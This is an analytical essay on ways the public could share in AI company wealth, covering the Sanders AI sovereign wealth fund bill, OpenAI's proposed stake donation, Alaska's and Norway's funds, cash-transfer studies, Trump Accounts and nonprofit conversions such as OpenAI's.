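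Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks when AI could pay for a transfer of 11% of American GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. The model assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that this share never grows, and that AI creates no new jobs. The remaining tasks are a bottleneck because cheap automated work cannot easily replace them. In the model, operating and safety costs take 60% of AI income, and the public receives 14.5% of the rest, based on the effective rate of federal corporate tax.

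Under these assumptions, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks machines can do, or 4.8 to 7.6 times under different cost assumptions. If the public received a third of the income after costs, the threshold would fall to about 3.2. The same formula gives about 1.6 for full nationalisation, so most of the improvement comes from the first, moderate increase in the public's share. A smaller transfer of 5% of GDP would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive at the present rate, or 1.9 times if the public received a third.

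The main result is difficult to take literally. If costs absorb 60% of AI income and the state collects 14.5% of the remainder, it receives 5.8% of the total. For that to equal 11% of GDP, AI income would have to be about 190% of GDP, which is impossible because AI income is part of GDP. If the public share were one-third, AI income would have to be about 83% of GDP. So on Nayebi's cost assumption, present taxes could not fund the transfer however capable AI became. The comparison between policies is more credible, and it shows that the public's share matters at least as much as the technology.

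Nayebi also finds that concentrated markets make the transfer easier to fund, because companies with few competitors earn more taxable profit. Those companies also charge customers more, so a government that breaks up an AI monopoly may lower prices but shrink the fund that pays the public's dividend.

### Why own shares at all?

A profit tax already resembles a shareholding. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, the federal government receives $21 of every $100 in taxable profit. If it also owned half the company's shares, it would have a claim on half of the other $79, bringing its total to $60.50. In principle, a 60.5% profit tax would give it the same claim.

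Dynan and colleagues point out some practical differences between taxes and public shareholdings. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up a large block of shares would meet more legal and political resistance. Shareholdings are also harder to avoid, because when companies move profits between countries to reduce their taxes, they leave more for shareholders, and the state would be one of them. Voters may also see a dividend on something they own as earned income rather than redistribution.

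Korinek and Lockwood add that shares work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares bring in little, but workers still earn wages that the state can tax. If AI replaces most workers, revenue from taxing wages falls just as the shares become more valuable. This is probably the best argument for public ownership, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which will happen. The insurance works only if the state gets the shares free or buys them early, before their price reflects the success it wants to insure against.

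### How the Sanders levy works

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, would create a fund that receives shares in AI companies for free through a levy. A company would owe the levy once its yearly gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million. These include receipts from large data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robots, and AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The fund would therefore own shares in chipmakers as well as model developers, which matters if income shifts towards hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect.

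The company pays by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of all shares. If the company has 100 shares, it issues another 100, and an investor with 10 shares then owns 5% of the company instead of 10%. The Treasury pays no cash for the shares, so a company worth $1,000 is still worth $1,000, and each share falls from $10 to $5. Charities lose in the same proportion as other owners, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from about a quarter to about an eighth.

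The Treasury receives its half in every class of share, including any that gives founders extra votes. A company that underpays owes shares up to 60% instead of 50%.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also taxes later share issues, although Sanders's own summary describes the levy as "one-time". Whenever a company issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the Treasury an equal number. This would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company worth $1,000, half of it already public, sells new shares for $100 to pay for a data centre that is worth exactly what it costs. The company is now worth $1,100, and the private half is worth $550. The new investors would only have bought shares worth the $100 they paid, so the earlier private owners are left with $450, down from $500. For them to break even, the data centre would have to be worth $200, twice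 its cost. A company could avoid this by borrowing or spending its profits, but young AI companies depend on selling shares.

Large technology companies would also have to separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not run another kind of business, share directors with a company outside AI, or belong to one. Microsoft, for example, could not keep both its office software and its shares in OpenAI. The aim is for the public to own half of a company's AI business without also owning half of its other businesses, such as advertising or groceries. But Google uses AI throughout its search engine, and 90 days is very little time to decide which parts of it count as the AI business.

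Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. It expires with the current Congress at the start of January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### The commission

The president appoints the fund's seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, but must choose from lists that congressional leaders supply. The Senate majority leader draws up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three, so if one party controls both chambers, the other party supplies no names. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners serve five years, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection depends on how courts view presidential power.

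The commissioners may not own shares in the AI companies, and for five years after leaving they may not work for any of them. They must publish their votes every quarter.

The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allow. With exactly half of the votes, it could block a decision but could not pass one against united opposition. Its directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and no shareholder could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The goals do not include a high return for the public. If the directors persuaded a company to keep workers it no longer needed, at a cost of $1 billion a year, the fund would bear half of that cost. The commission may think this worthwhile, but people expecting a dividend may disagree.

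### Where would the dividend come from?

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion. Dividing all of that among roughly 342 million people would give each about $1,020 and leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. The payment would not be automatic, because the bill authorises Congress to spend the money but leaves each year's decision to later legislation.

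The fund would also have little income to distribute. Under the bill, no distribution can require the fund to sell shares. Without sales, its main income would be dividends, and AI companies pay small ones or none. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Fortune (2026) likewise asks how the government would earn income from companies that are growing fast and need all their cash.

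The commission could press for higher dividends, but private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together earned before tax in their latest financial years (about $557 billion), and much of those earnings came from businesses that the bill would split off.

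The fund could still sell shares. The bill bars only distributions that *require* a sale, and a court might read this as leaving the commission free to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. It would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares a year without pushing down the price. If it paid out only the dividends it received, it would avoid these problems and keep its votes, but the first cheques would be closer to $100 than $1,000.

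### OpenAI's offer of donated shares

Companies could also donate shares, as OpenAI proposed in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates to 6 April. The paper recommends a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, AI companies would provide the initial money, and the fund would invest in long-term assets and pay the returns to Americans. OpenAI's paper calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so they do not commit the company to any action.

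OpenAI first approached the White House privately more than a year before the news came out in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Accounts of the stake's size range from 1% to 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July, Altman was suggesting that every leading American developer give 5% to a single public fund, and had raised the idea with Trump and two cabinet members, according to Tom's Hardware.

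A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman's model was a cross between Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children. The technology investor Brad Gerstner had campaigned for such accounts under the name Invest America. The two models differ in who controls the shares. A state fund could vote them, whereas Gerstner's approach gives each child their own investment and gives the government no block of votes.

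The sums are much smaller than under the Sanders bill. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The Fulcrum estimates that similar gifts from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would bring the total to around $800 billion. If each fund could somehow pay out 5% a year, the payments would be:

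| Source of the fund | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and the other large AI companies | about $800 billion | about $117 |
| 50% of AI companies under the Sanders bill | about $7 trillion | about $1,020 |

Even the largest of these is a small fraction of the $12,000 that Nayebi's transfer would give each adult. The donated funds would have to grow many times larger before they could replace anyone's wages.

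In early July the Financial Times described the talks as conceptual, and that month's reports mention no agreement. It is unclear whether the talks had led to anything by December 2026. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without one, using money under an existing law, the CHIPS Act. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that Intel's shares had since risen by nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had also risen. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government often acquired its stakes in other companies in return for federal money that was originally meant to be given without requiring a stake.

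### A state that regulates what it owns

Government approval already affects when AI companies can sell their products. Around the time of the July talks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and a delay had cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would have lost about $4.3 billion. Under the Sanders bill, a safety rule that cut the value of the whole industry by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion. Public shareholdings would therefore give officials a reason to approve a model they had doubts about, or to treat companies in which the government owns shares more leniently than others.

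One reply is that taxes create a similar conflict, since a government that collects 21% of profits also gains when companies grow. But that revenue goes into a large budget, where few people would notice a fall. A fall in a named fund that sends everyone a cheque would be much more visible.

Supporters of the bill also argue that public votes can make AI safer. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) welcomes the attempt to give the public influence by means other than regulation, although it prefers a different plan. The commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI, and its directors could vote to delay a dangerous model before any agency acted. This might work as long as commissioners care more about safety than the dividend. A passive fund without votes would be less exposed to political pressure, but it would still profit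 from lax regulation and would give up the influence that Sanders wants.

Zuckerman's suspicion that AI companies want insurance against regulation applies most to a donated stake, because the company chooses when to offer it. The Decoder raises the same suspicion, and an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the proposal looked more like an attempt to win the administration's favour than a way to share benefits with the public. The government could also put pressure on companies, since a company waiting for permission to release a model may not feel free to refuse a request for shares.

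Owning half of every competitor creates a different problem. The fund earns roughly the same whichever company wins a customer, but it earns more if none of them cuts its prices. The bill therefore forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour or have that effect. This rule could also prevent the commission from doing much of what it is meant to do. If it wanted every AI company to delay a dangerous type of model for six months, voting for the delay at only one company would make that company fall behind, and voting for it at all of them would arguably coordinate competitors. A regulator could instead require every company to delay.

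### Takings, capital flight and bailouts

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts do not usually treat a tax as a taking, which may be why the bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity. But companies would owe shares instead of money, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it. Defenders could answer that the levy takes no one's existing shares, because companies would issue new ones. If the courts still required compensation at market value, the government would owe about $7 trillion and the public would have no net gain.

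The companies could also argue that a levy on half of their equity is a property tax and therefore a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Dividing this levy that way would be unworkable. Neither objection applies to ordinary profit taxes or truly voluntary gifts.

The effect on investment depends on whether people expect the levy. In theory, a surprise levy on existing wealth is one of the least harmful taxes, because nobody can undo an investment already made. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, since a government that can seize wealth once cannot easily promise never to do so again. The Sanders bill would keep applying the levy to new companies. Any start-up that passed $200 million in AI receipts would owe half its shares, so its founders and investors would expect to lose half from the beginning. A company with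 $199 million would owe nothing, so it would have a strong reason to stop growing.

Most existing companies could not escape the bill by moving abroad. An American AI company that moves its headquarters generally still counts as American if its old shareholders keep more than half the stock, or if it keeps its management and significant business in the United States. The bill's definition covers any corporation, but American officials can't easily make a new company founded in London issue shares to the US Treasury. They could threaten to shut it out of the American market, which few AI companies could do without, but carrying out the threat would also deprive American customers of its products.

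The bill only partly addresses Kimball's warning about bailouts. It forbids using the fund's money to save a failing company, but Congress could still bail the company out with ordinary tax revenue if lawmakers feared that everyone would lose their dividend.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would not lose money it had invested, but payments from the fund would still shrink. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the 5% payment would fall from about $1,020 to about $510, perhaps in the same year that a stock market crash put people out of work. Dynan and colleagues warn that Congress might also treat expected gains on the shares as certain and commit to spending it could not afford. A smaller initial payment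 would reduce that risk.

### What Americans say they want

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. This concern may make people more likely to support any plan to make AI companies pay, but it does not show which plan they would choose.

A survey of 12,000 Americans, reported by Ramamurti in 2025 and also cited by Dynan and colleagues, came closer to the question. Respondents were asked to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work and that goods were plentiful, and then asked, "What's the best way to make sure people have income?" Of the respondents, 39% chose a guaranteed public job for anyone who wants one, 31% chose a monthly cash payment to every adult, 6% wanted no general government help, and 24% were unsure.

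Public ownership of AI companies was not among the answers, so the survey did not measure support for the Sanders bill or OpenAI's fund. The cash payment is the closest answer to what either would provide. In the same survey, 67% thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad, even though the question said that robots could do the work better and more cheaply. The most popular answer was a job, which a public dividend would not provide, though it would replace some of the lost income.

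## Public wealth funds and personal accounts

A government that obtains cash or shares from AI companies can keep them in one fund for the whole population or divide them among personal accounts. Alaska, Norway and Texas have run collective funds for decades, mostly with oil money. National personal accounts have a shorter record, and Trump Accounts, the American version for children, opened in July 2026.

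### How a fund grows or shrinks

One equation describes how the size of a fund changes from year to year:

next year's fund = this year's fund × (1 + real return − payout rate) + new deposits

The real return is what the investments earn after inflation. Suppose a fund starts with $100 billion, pays out 5% a year and receives no deposits. Its first payment is about $5 billion, and what happens after that depends on the return (all figures are in today's prices):

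| Real return | Fund after 10 years | Fund after 30 years | Yearly payment after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $82 billion | $55 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 7% | $122 billion | $181 billion | $9.1 billion |

In 2017, Norway's government lowered its estimate of the long-run real return on its investments from 4% to 3%. At a 3% return, a $100 billion fund that paid out 5% a year would need $2 billion in new deposits each year to stay the same size. Without new deposits, the 5% payout in the Sanders bill would last only if AI shares did clearly better than Norway expects of its investments.

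Suppose AI share prices halve. A $100 billion fund that holds only AI shares drops to $50 billion, and its payment drops from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A fund of the same size with 30% of its money in AI shares drops to $85 billion and pays $4.25 billion, provided its other assets hold their value. If both funds then earn 5% and keep paying out 5%, neither recovers, because the payments use up the whole return.

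In practice other assets would probably fall too. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates how an "AI correction" would affect Norway's fund, which holds shares in thousands of companies worldwide. In this scenario AI spending fails to raise productivity, the fund's shares lose 53%, its bonds gain 10%, and the fund loses 35% overall, or about 7.4 trillion kroner. The previous year's estimate, for a milder version of the scenario, was an 18% loss. Owning many companies therefore gives less protection than the simple arithmetic suggests, and most of the protection in this scenario comes from bonds.

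In 2026, Norway's finance ministry asked the central bank about this concentration. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* advised against limiting how much the fund may hold in any one company or sector. A sector limit would miss the many companies outside the technology sector whose prices also depend on AI, and lower limits on single companies would have consistently reduced returns since 1994. The bank prefers to accept the risk and report it publicly.

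A fund can protect recipients from a crash by basing its payments on its average value over several years. If a fund is worth $100 billion for four years and then falls to $50 billion, its five-year average is $90 billion and a 5% payment is $4.5 billion. But that is 9% of the money left, so the fund will keep shrinking unless returns are very good. Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's fund, worries most about a slump that lasts a decade. He pointed out, in remarks reported in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*, that payments from the fund could fall just as tax revenue dropped and unemployment costs rose.

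### Alaska, Norway and Texas

The three funds use quite different rules:

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Texas Permanent School Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income | All the state's net income from oil and gas | Royalties and other income from land set aside for schools |
| Investments | A global mix, including property and private companies | About 70% shares and 30% bonds, almost all outside Norway | A global mix, including property and private companies |
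| Payout | 5% of the average value over five years, to the state budget | About 3% of its value over time, to the state budget | At most 6% of the average value over four years, to schools |
| Protection | The constitution protects the principal, but not the earnings or the dividend | Ordinary law and agreement among the main parties | The constitution protects the principal and limits the payout |

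Only Alaska sends money directly to residents. Norway's payout helps to fund public services for everyone, and Texas's goes to school districts.

Texas has the strictest payout rule. Besides the 6% limit, the fund may not pay out more over any ten years than it earned in that time. This only partly prevents the steady decline in the first row of the table above, because the rule counts returns before inflation. Changing the rule requires approval from two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and then a majority of voters.

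Norway's fund is by far the largest and has the weakest legal protection, since a simple majority in parliament could decide to spend it. Norwegian governments have nonetheless kept roughly to the spending rule since 2001, helped by broad agreement among the parties and an economy that was already rich. The fund must also keep close to 70% of its assets in shares, so after the AI correction in the stress test it would have to buy about 2.7 trillion kroner of shares while prices were low. A government under pressure to sell would find those purchases hard to defend, which is a reason to have the 70% rule in place beforehand.

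Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had no such discipline. It became independent in 1968 and saved part of its income from phosphate mining in a trust meant to support Nauruans after the mining ended. The trust was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its managers bought hotels and office towers, lost money on bad investments and borrowed against the assets, while the government ran deficits and published few accounts. Most of the money had gone by the early 2000s, when the phosphate was also running out. In 2004 receivers acting for a creditor took over the trust's Australian properties, including a Melbourne skyscraper called Nauru House. In terms of the equation, the trust had poor returns and no effective limit on its payout rate, and people outside the government could see neither number. Nauru started a new fund in 2015, with donor governments such as Australia helping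 to oversee it.

### How Alaska sets its dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000 in 1977. It is now worth $91.9 billion after earning 12.42% in its latest financial year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The dividend is only loosely tied to the fund's performance. Each eligible resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 payment was a record, even though the fund's investments lost about 1% that year.

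For more than thirty years, a formula tied the dividend to the fund's earnings. The governor departed from it in 2016 by vetoing about half the money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs a yearly vote like any other spending. Lawmakers widely consider the formula unaffordable, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the dividend is often one of the last budget items they settle.

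Some of the variation comes from extra payments for energy costs, which added $662 in 2022 and, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*, $298.17 in 2024. Excluding these payments, the dividend took about half of the state's yearly withdrawal from the fund in 2022. By 2024 negotiators had settled on a quarter, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the 2026 dividend was again $1,000, plus $200 for energy, and went to nearly 600,000 people. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts that year's withdrawal at $4.0 billion, so the basic dividend took about 15%.

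Money from the Alaska Permanent Fund that isn't paid out as dividends goes to state services. Alaska has no personal income tax, and the fund provides about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. In April 2026 the state House voted for a $1,500 dividend, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The final compromise reduced the total to $1,200, which saved about $180 million. The same budget gave education an extra $144 million, according to Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent.

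Families can't plan around Alaska's dividend, which fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023. Some people may still think a public fund should work this way because it lets legislatures weigh competing needs each year. Even a modest dividend can require a lot of capital when a state also relies on the fund to pay for services. Alaska's fund holds about $150,000 for each person who receives the $1,000 dividend. Sanders's proposed fund would start with about $20,500 for each American.

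### Where the comparison with oil fails

Alaska and Norway owned much of their oil before they created their funds, so they didn't need to take shares from anyone. Oil fields also cannot move to another country, and selling oil brings in cash. Cameron points out that AI companies, by contrast, reinvest their profits.

The risks differ as well. Norway reduces its dependence on oil and gas by investing the income in businesses around the world, whereas a fund of AI shares would start out concentrated in one industry. The fund could sell some AI shares each year and buy other assets, but this would weaken the insurance against lost wages that Korinek and Lockwood value. A reasonable compromise might be to sell most of the shares gradually but keep more of them than an ordinary investor would.

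Oil also runs out, which gives Norway a reason to save for people who will live after it is gone. AI income may keep growing, and later generations may be much richer than people today. The case for saving AI wealth is instead about ownership, because people born into an economy with little paid work would have no wages to buy shares with.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), the MP who chairs the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help private companies make profits. It would build on an existing state investor, the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Access to the electricity grid is one such asset. By July 2026 another 315 data centre projects had applied to join the British grid, and some companies had been offered connection dates as late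 as 2033. If the state could connect a data centre five years early, and the centre earned £100 million a year above its costs, the earlier date would be worth up to £500 million to the company. The state could ask for part of this value in shares.

A grid connection, like an oil field, is scarce and stays in the country. But a quicker connection for a data centre may delay one for a factory or a housing estate, and ministers would have a financial reason to favour the data centre. The fund would also miss most of the profit that foreign companies make from selling AI models to British customers. Byrne hopes that a visible public stake would win support for AI, and cites a King's College London poll from May in which only 7% of the British public expected society to share the benefits fairly.

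### What people do with regular cash

A common worry about dividends is that people will stop working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) tests this by comparing Alaska after its dividend began in 1982 with a weighted average of other states that closely resembled Alaska before then. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

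One explanation is that some people work less when they have more money, while everyone's extra spending creates jobs in local businesses. The data fit this explanation, since employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. Still, the study covers one unusual state, and the payment is typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year, which is too little for most people to give up a job.

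OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund, tested a much larger payment. It randomly chose 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, so the $12,000 a year in payments left them roughly $10,500 better off. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to other people. They also reported less stress and more secure access to food, but these gains faded after the first year.

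The OpenResearch payment equals the $12,000 a year in Nayebi's model, so the trial is the better guide to what a large AI dividend might do. But it tested temporary cash on top of wages, so it cannot show how people would live if the payment permanently replaced their wages. The recipients were also too few to affect prices or jobs in their towns. If AI did most of the work, a small drop in working hours would matter much less than it does now.

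Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that equal payments would use up the revenue from AI regardless of need, and that the money would be better spent on new jobs and a basic floor for workers. The money that would give every American about $1,020 a year under the Sanders bill could instead give 10 million displaced workers $35,000 each. However, it is difficult to work out who lost a job because of AI, and much of the appeal of an equal dividend is that it avoids that question.

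### Trump Accounts and Anthropic's proposal

Under a 2025 tax law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Older children can have accounts, but without the government's $1,000. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that nearly 70 million accounts existed by October 2026, more than 60 million of them through automatic enrolment. Parents still have to claim an account before they can manage it. Apart from donated shares, the accounts may hold only low-cost funds that track a broad stock market index.

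At a real return of 5%, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents always pay the maximum would have about $143,000. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, even though the government gives each newborn the same amount. Family contributions have been modest so far. Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* that 60% of contributions in that period were below $100. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump Accounts explained* that friends and family had contributed more than $1 billion by the end of November, which is roughly $15 per account.

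In November 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, said it would give one newly issued share to every active account. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match this with another share in 2027. The two shares were worth about $255 per child at the price on the day of the announcement. Lin calculates that if all 70 million accounts qualified, SpaceX's contribution would dilute existing owners by about 0.5% but reduce their voting power by only about 0.1%, because the donated shares carry one vote each while another class carries ten. Musk would still control about 82% of the votes.

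Families cannot refuse donated shares. They generally cannot sell them for five years, or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17 if that comes sooner (Almazora, 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*). The selling restriction makes it easier for wealthy donors to give, because it prevents a rush of sales that would push down the share price, but it leaves the children with the risk that the price falls anyway. SpaceX shares lost 13% between 16 October and 25 November, and a family that already held them could not have sold. The rules are temporary, and a court might decide that a ban on selling is the kind of investment decision that the law doesn't allow.

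Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes extending such accounts to adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually including everyone of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move house, and AI shares could provide some of the funding. In *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Windfall Trust considered this better aimed at the effects of AI than Trump Accounts, but questioned Anthropic's commitment while the company had promised none of its own shares. Anthropic has since promised 5% of its shares, but to a fund it owns rather than to people's accounts.

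Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon. At a 5% return, $1,000 deposited today would grow to about $1,280 in five years, roughly a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. Accounts of this size would supplement unemployment insurance. A child would have far more time to benefit from them than a 50-year-old worker.

### One fund or many accounts

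Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI shares the government obtained into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The administration had dropped an earlier plan for such a fund in 2025 because of concern about the national debt.

The choice between a public wealth fund and personal accounts affects who controls companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives the least, since people depend on the state to keep taxing the owners. A public wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder, and universal basic capital (a share of capital for everyone) lets people vote as shareholders themselves. Trammell and Ho argue that citizens' control over capital might matter once human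 work has little value, because workers could no longer defend their interests by going on strike. As a counterargument, they note that rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly, without giving them control of capital.

The SpaceX gift shows how little control small shareholdings can bring. Even if all 70 million accounts received a share from the company and their owners voted together, they would hold about 0.1% of the votes. A fund with one large block could have more influence, but it might use that influence for political ends.

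Individual ownership also raises the question of whether people may sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many who needed money sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to build large holdings. Growiec and colleagues therefore conclude that universal basic capital should bar people from transferring or accumulating shares, because otherwise it would stop reducing inequality. The state would also have to forbid loans against the shares, or people could sign over their future dividends to a lender. Such rules protect the long-run distribution of wealth, but they would stop someone from using the capital to pay for an operation or start a business. Anthropic's limited withdrawals are a compromise between protecting that distribution and letting people use their capital.

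When prices fall, a collective fund spreads the loss across the population and, if it bases payouts on a multi-year average, over several years. In a personal account, the loss depends on when the owner cashes out. Suppose share prices halve in 2044. A young adult who cashed in $2,400 the year before keeps all of it, while one who turns 18 just after the crash has $1,200. The second can wait for a recovery only if they don't need the money for rent or college.

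Personal accounts have the most difficulty covering people born later, because each new child needs a new deposit. A baby born in the United States in 2029 will not get $1,000 unless Congress extends the programme, whereas a baby born in Alaska next year can share in the dividend without a new deposit. From 2005 the British government put at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for each child born since September 2002, but a new government ended the payments for children born after the start of January 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them, so individual ownership did protect their money from later politicians. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have never claimed their accounts, and the same could happen in a programme that enrolled more than 60 million children automatically.

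Universal basic capital could avoid this problem if each person's shares returned to a common pool at death. About 3.1 million Americans die each year and 3.6 million are born, so the returned shares would cover most newborns, and the state would have to provide the rest. But shares that nobody can sell or inherit are close to an equal claim on one public fund. Some proposals combine the two forms. Three associates of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, suggested a California wealth fund in which every resident over 18 would own shares. A legislature would find it harder to divert dividends on shares held in people's own names than to cut a payment like Alaska's, and one manager could still invest all the money together.

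## Charities created when a nonprofit becomes a business

A charity can also acquire a large stake in an AI company when a nonprofit becomes a business, without a tax or a gift. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it reorganised its business in October 2025, the nonprofit had to receive fair value for the rights it gave up. Lawyers call this a conversion, and a charity that receives the value is a conversion foundation. American hospitals and health insurers went through hundreds of conversions between the 1980s and the 2000s. Some created foundations with billions of dollars, but others left almost nothing for charity.

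### Why the assets stay charitable

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to its founders or managers. It holds its property for the purpose stated in its founding document, and people donate to it on that understanding. If it sells its business or closes, the property must go to another charitable use. If the original purpose has become impossible, a court can approve a close substitute under the doctrine of *cy pres* (Old French for "as near as possible"). For example, a charity set up to run a polio hospital might turn to other childhood diseases.

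The rule covers the full value of a business, including its customers and prospects. Suppose a nonprofit health plan owns buildings and savings worth $10 million, but its 200,000 members make it worth $100 million to a buyer. If the managers buy it for $10 million, charity loses $90 million, even though the price matches the value of the assets in the plan's accounts.

A conversion starts with a valuation. The people who supply the figures often expect to run the new company and own shares in it, so they gain from a low estimate. The company then pays the charity in cash or shares. Cash is safe, while shares gain value if the business grows and lose it if the business fails. Somebody must also decide the new charity's purpose and choose its board.

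Finally, the state's attorney general reviews the conversion, and a health insurer usually also needs an insurance commissioner's approval. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

### How California learned to charge the full price

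PacifiCare, a California health plan, converted in 1984 at a valuation of $360,000. About a year later the stock market valued it at around $45 million, more than a hundred times as much. Some of that increase came from new investors' money, but it is hard to believe all of it did. State officials had little experience with such deals and relied heavily on the companies' own numbers.

In 1993, Blue Cross of California, a much larger insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept the rest. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit parent still existed and controlled WellPoint. Consumer groups and the state regulator disagreed. Blue Cross first offered about $100 million over twenty years, but eventually agreed to give the full value of the business to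 charity.

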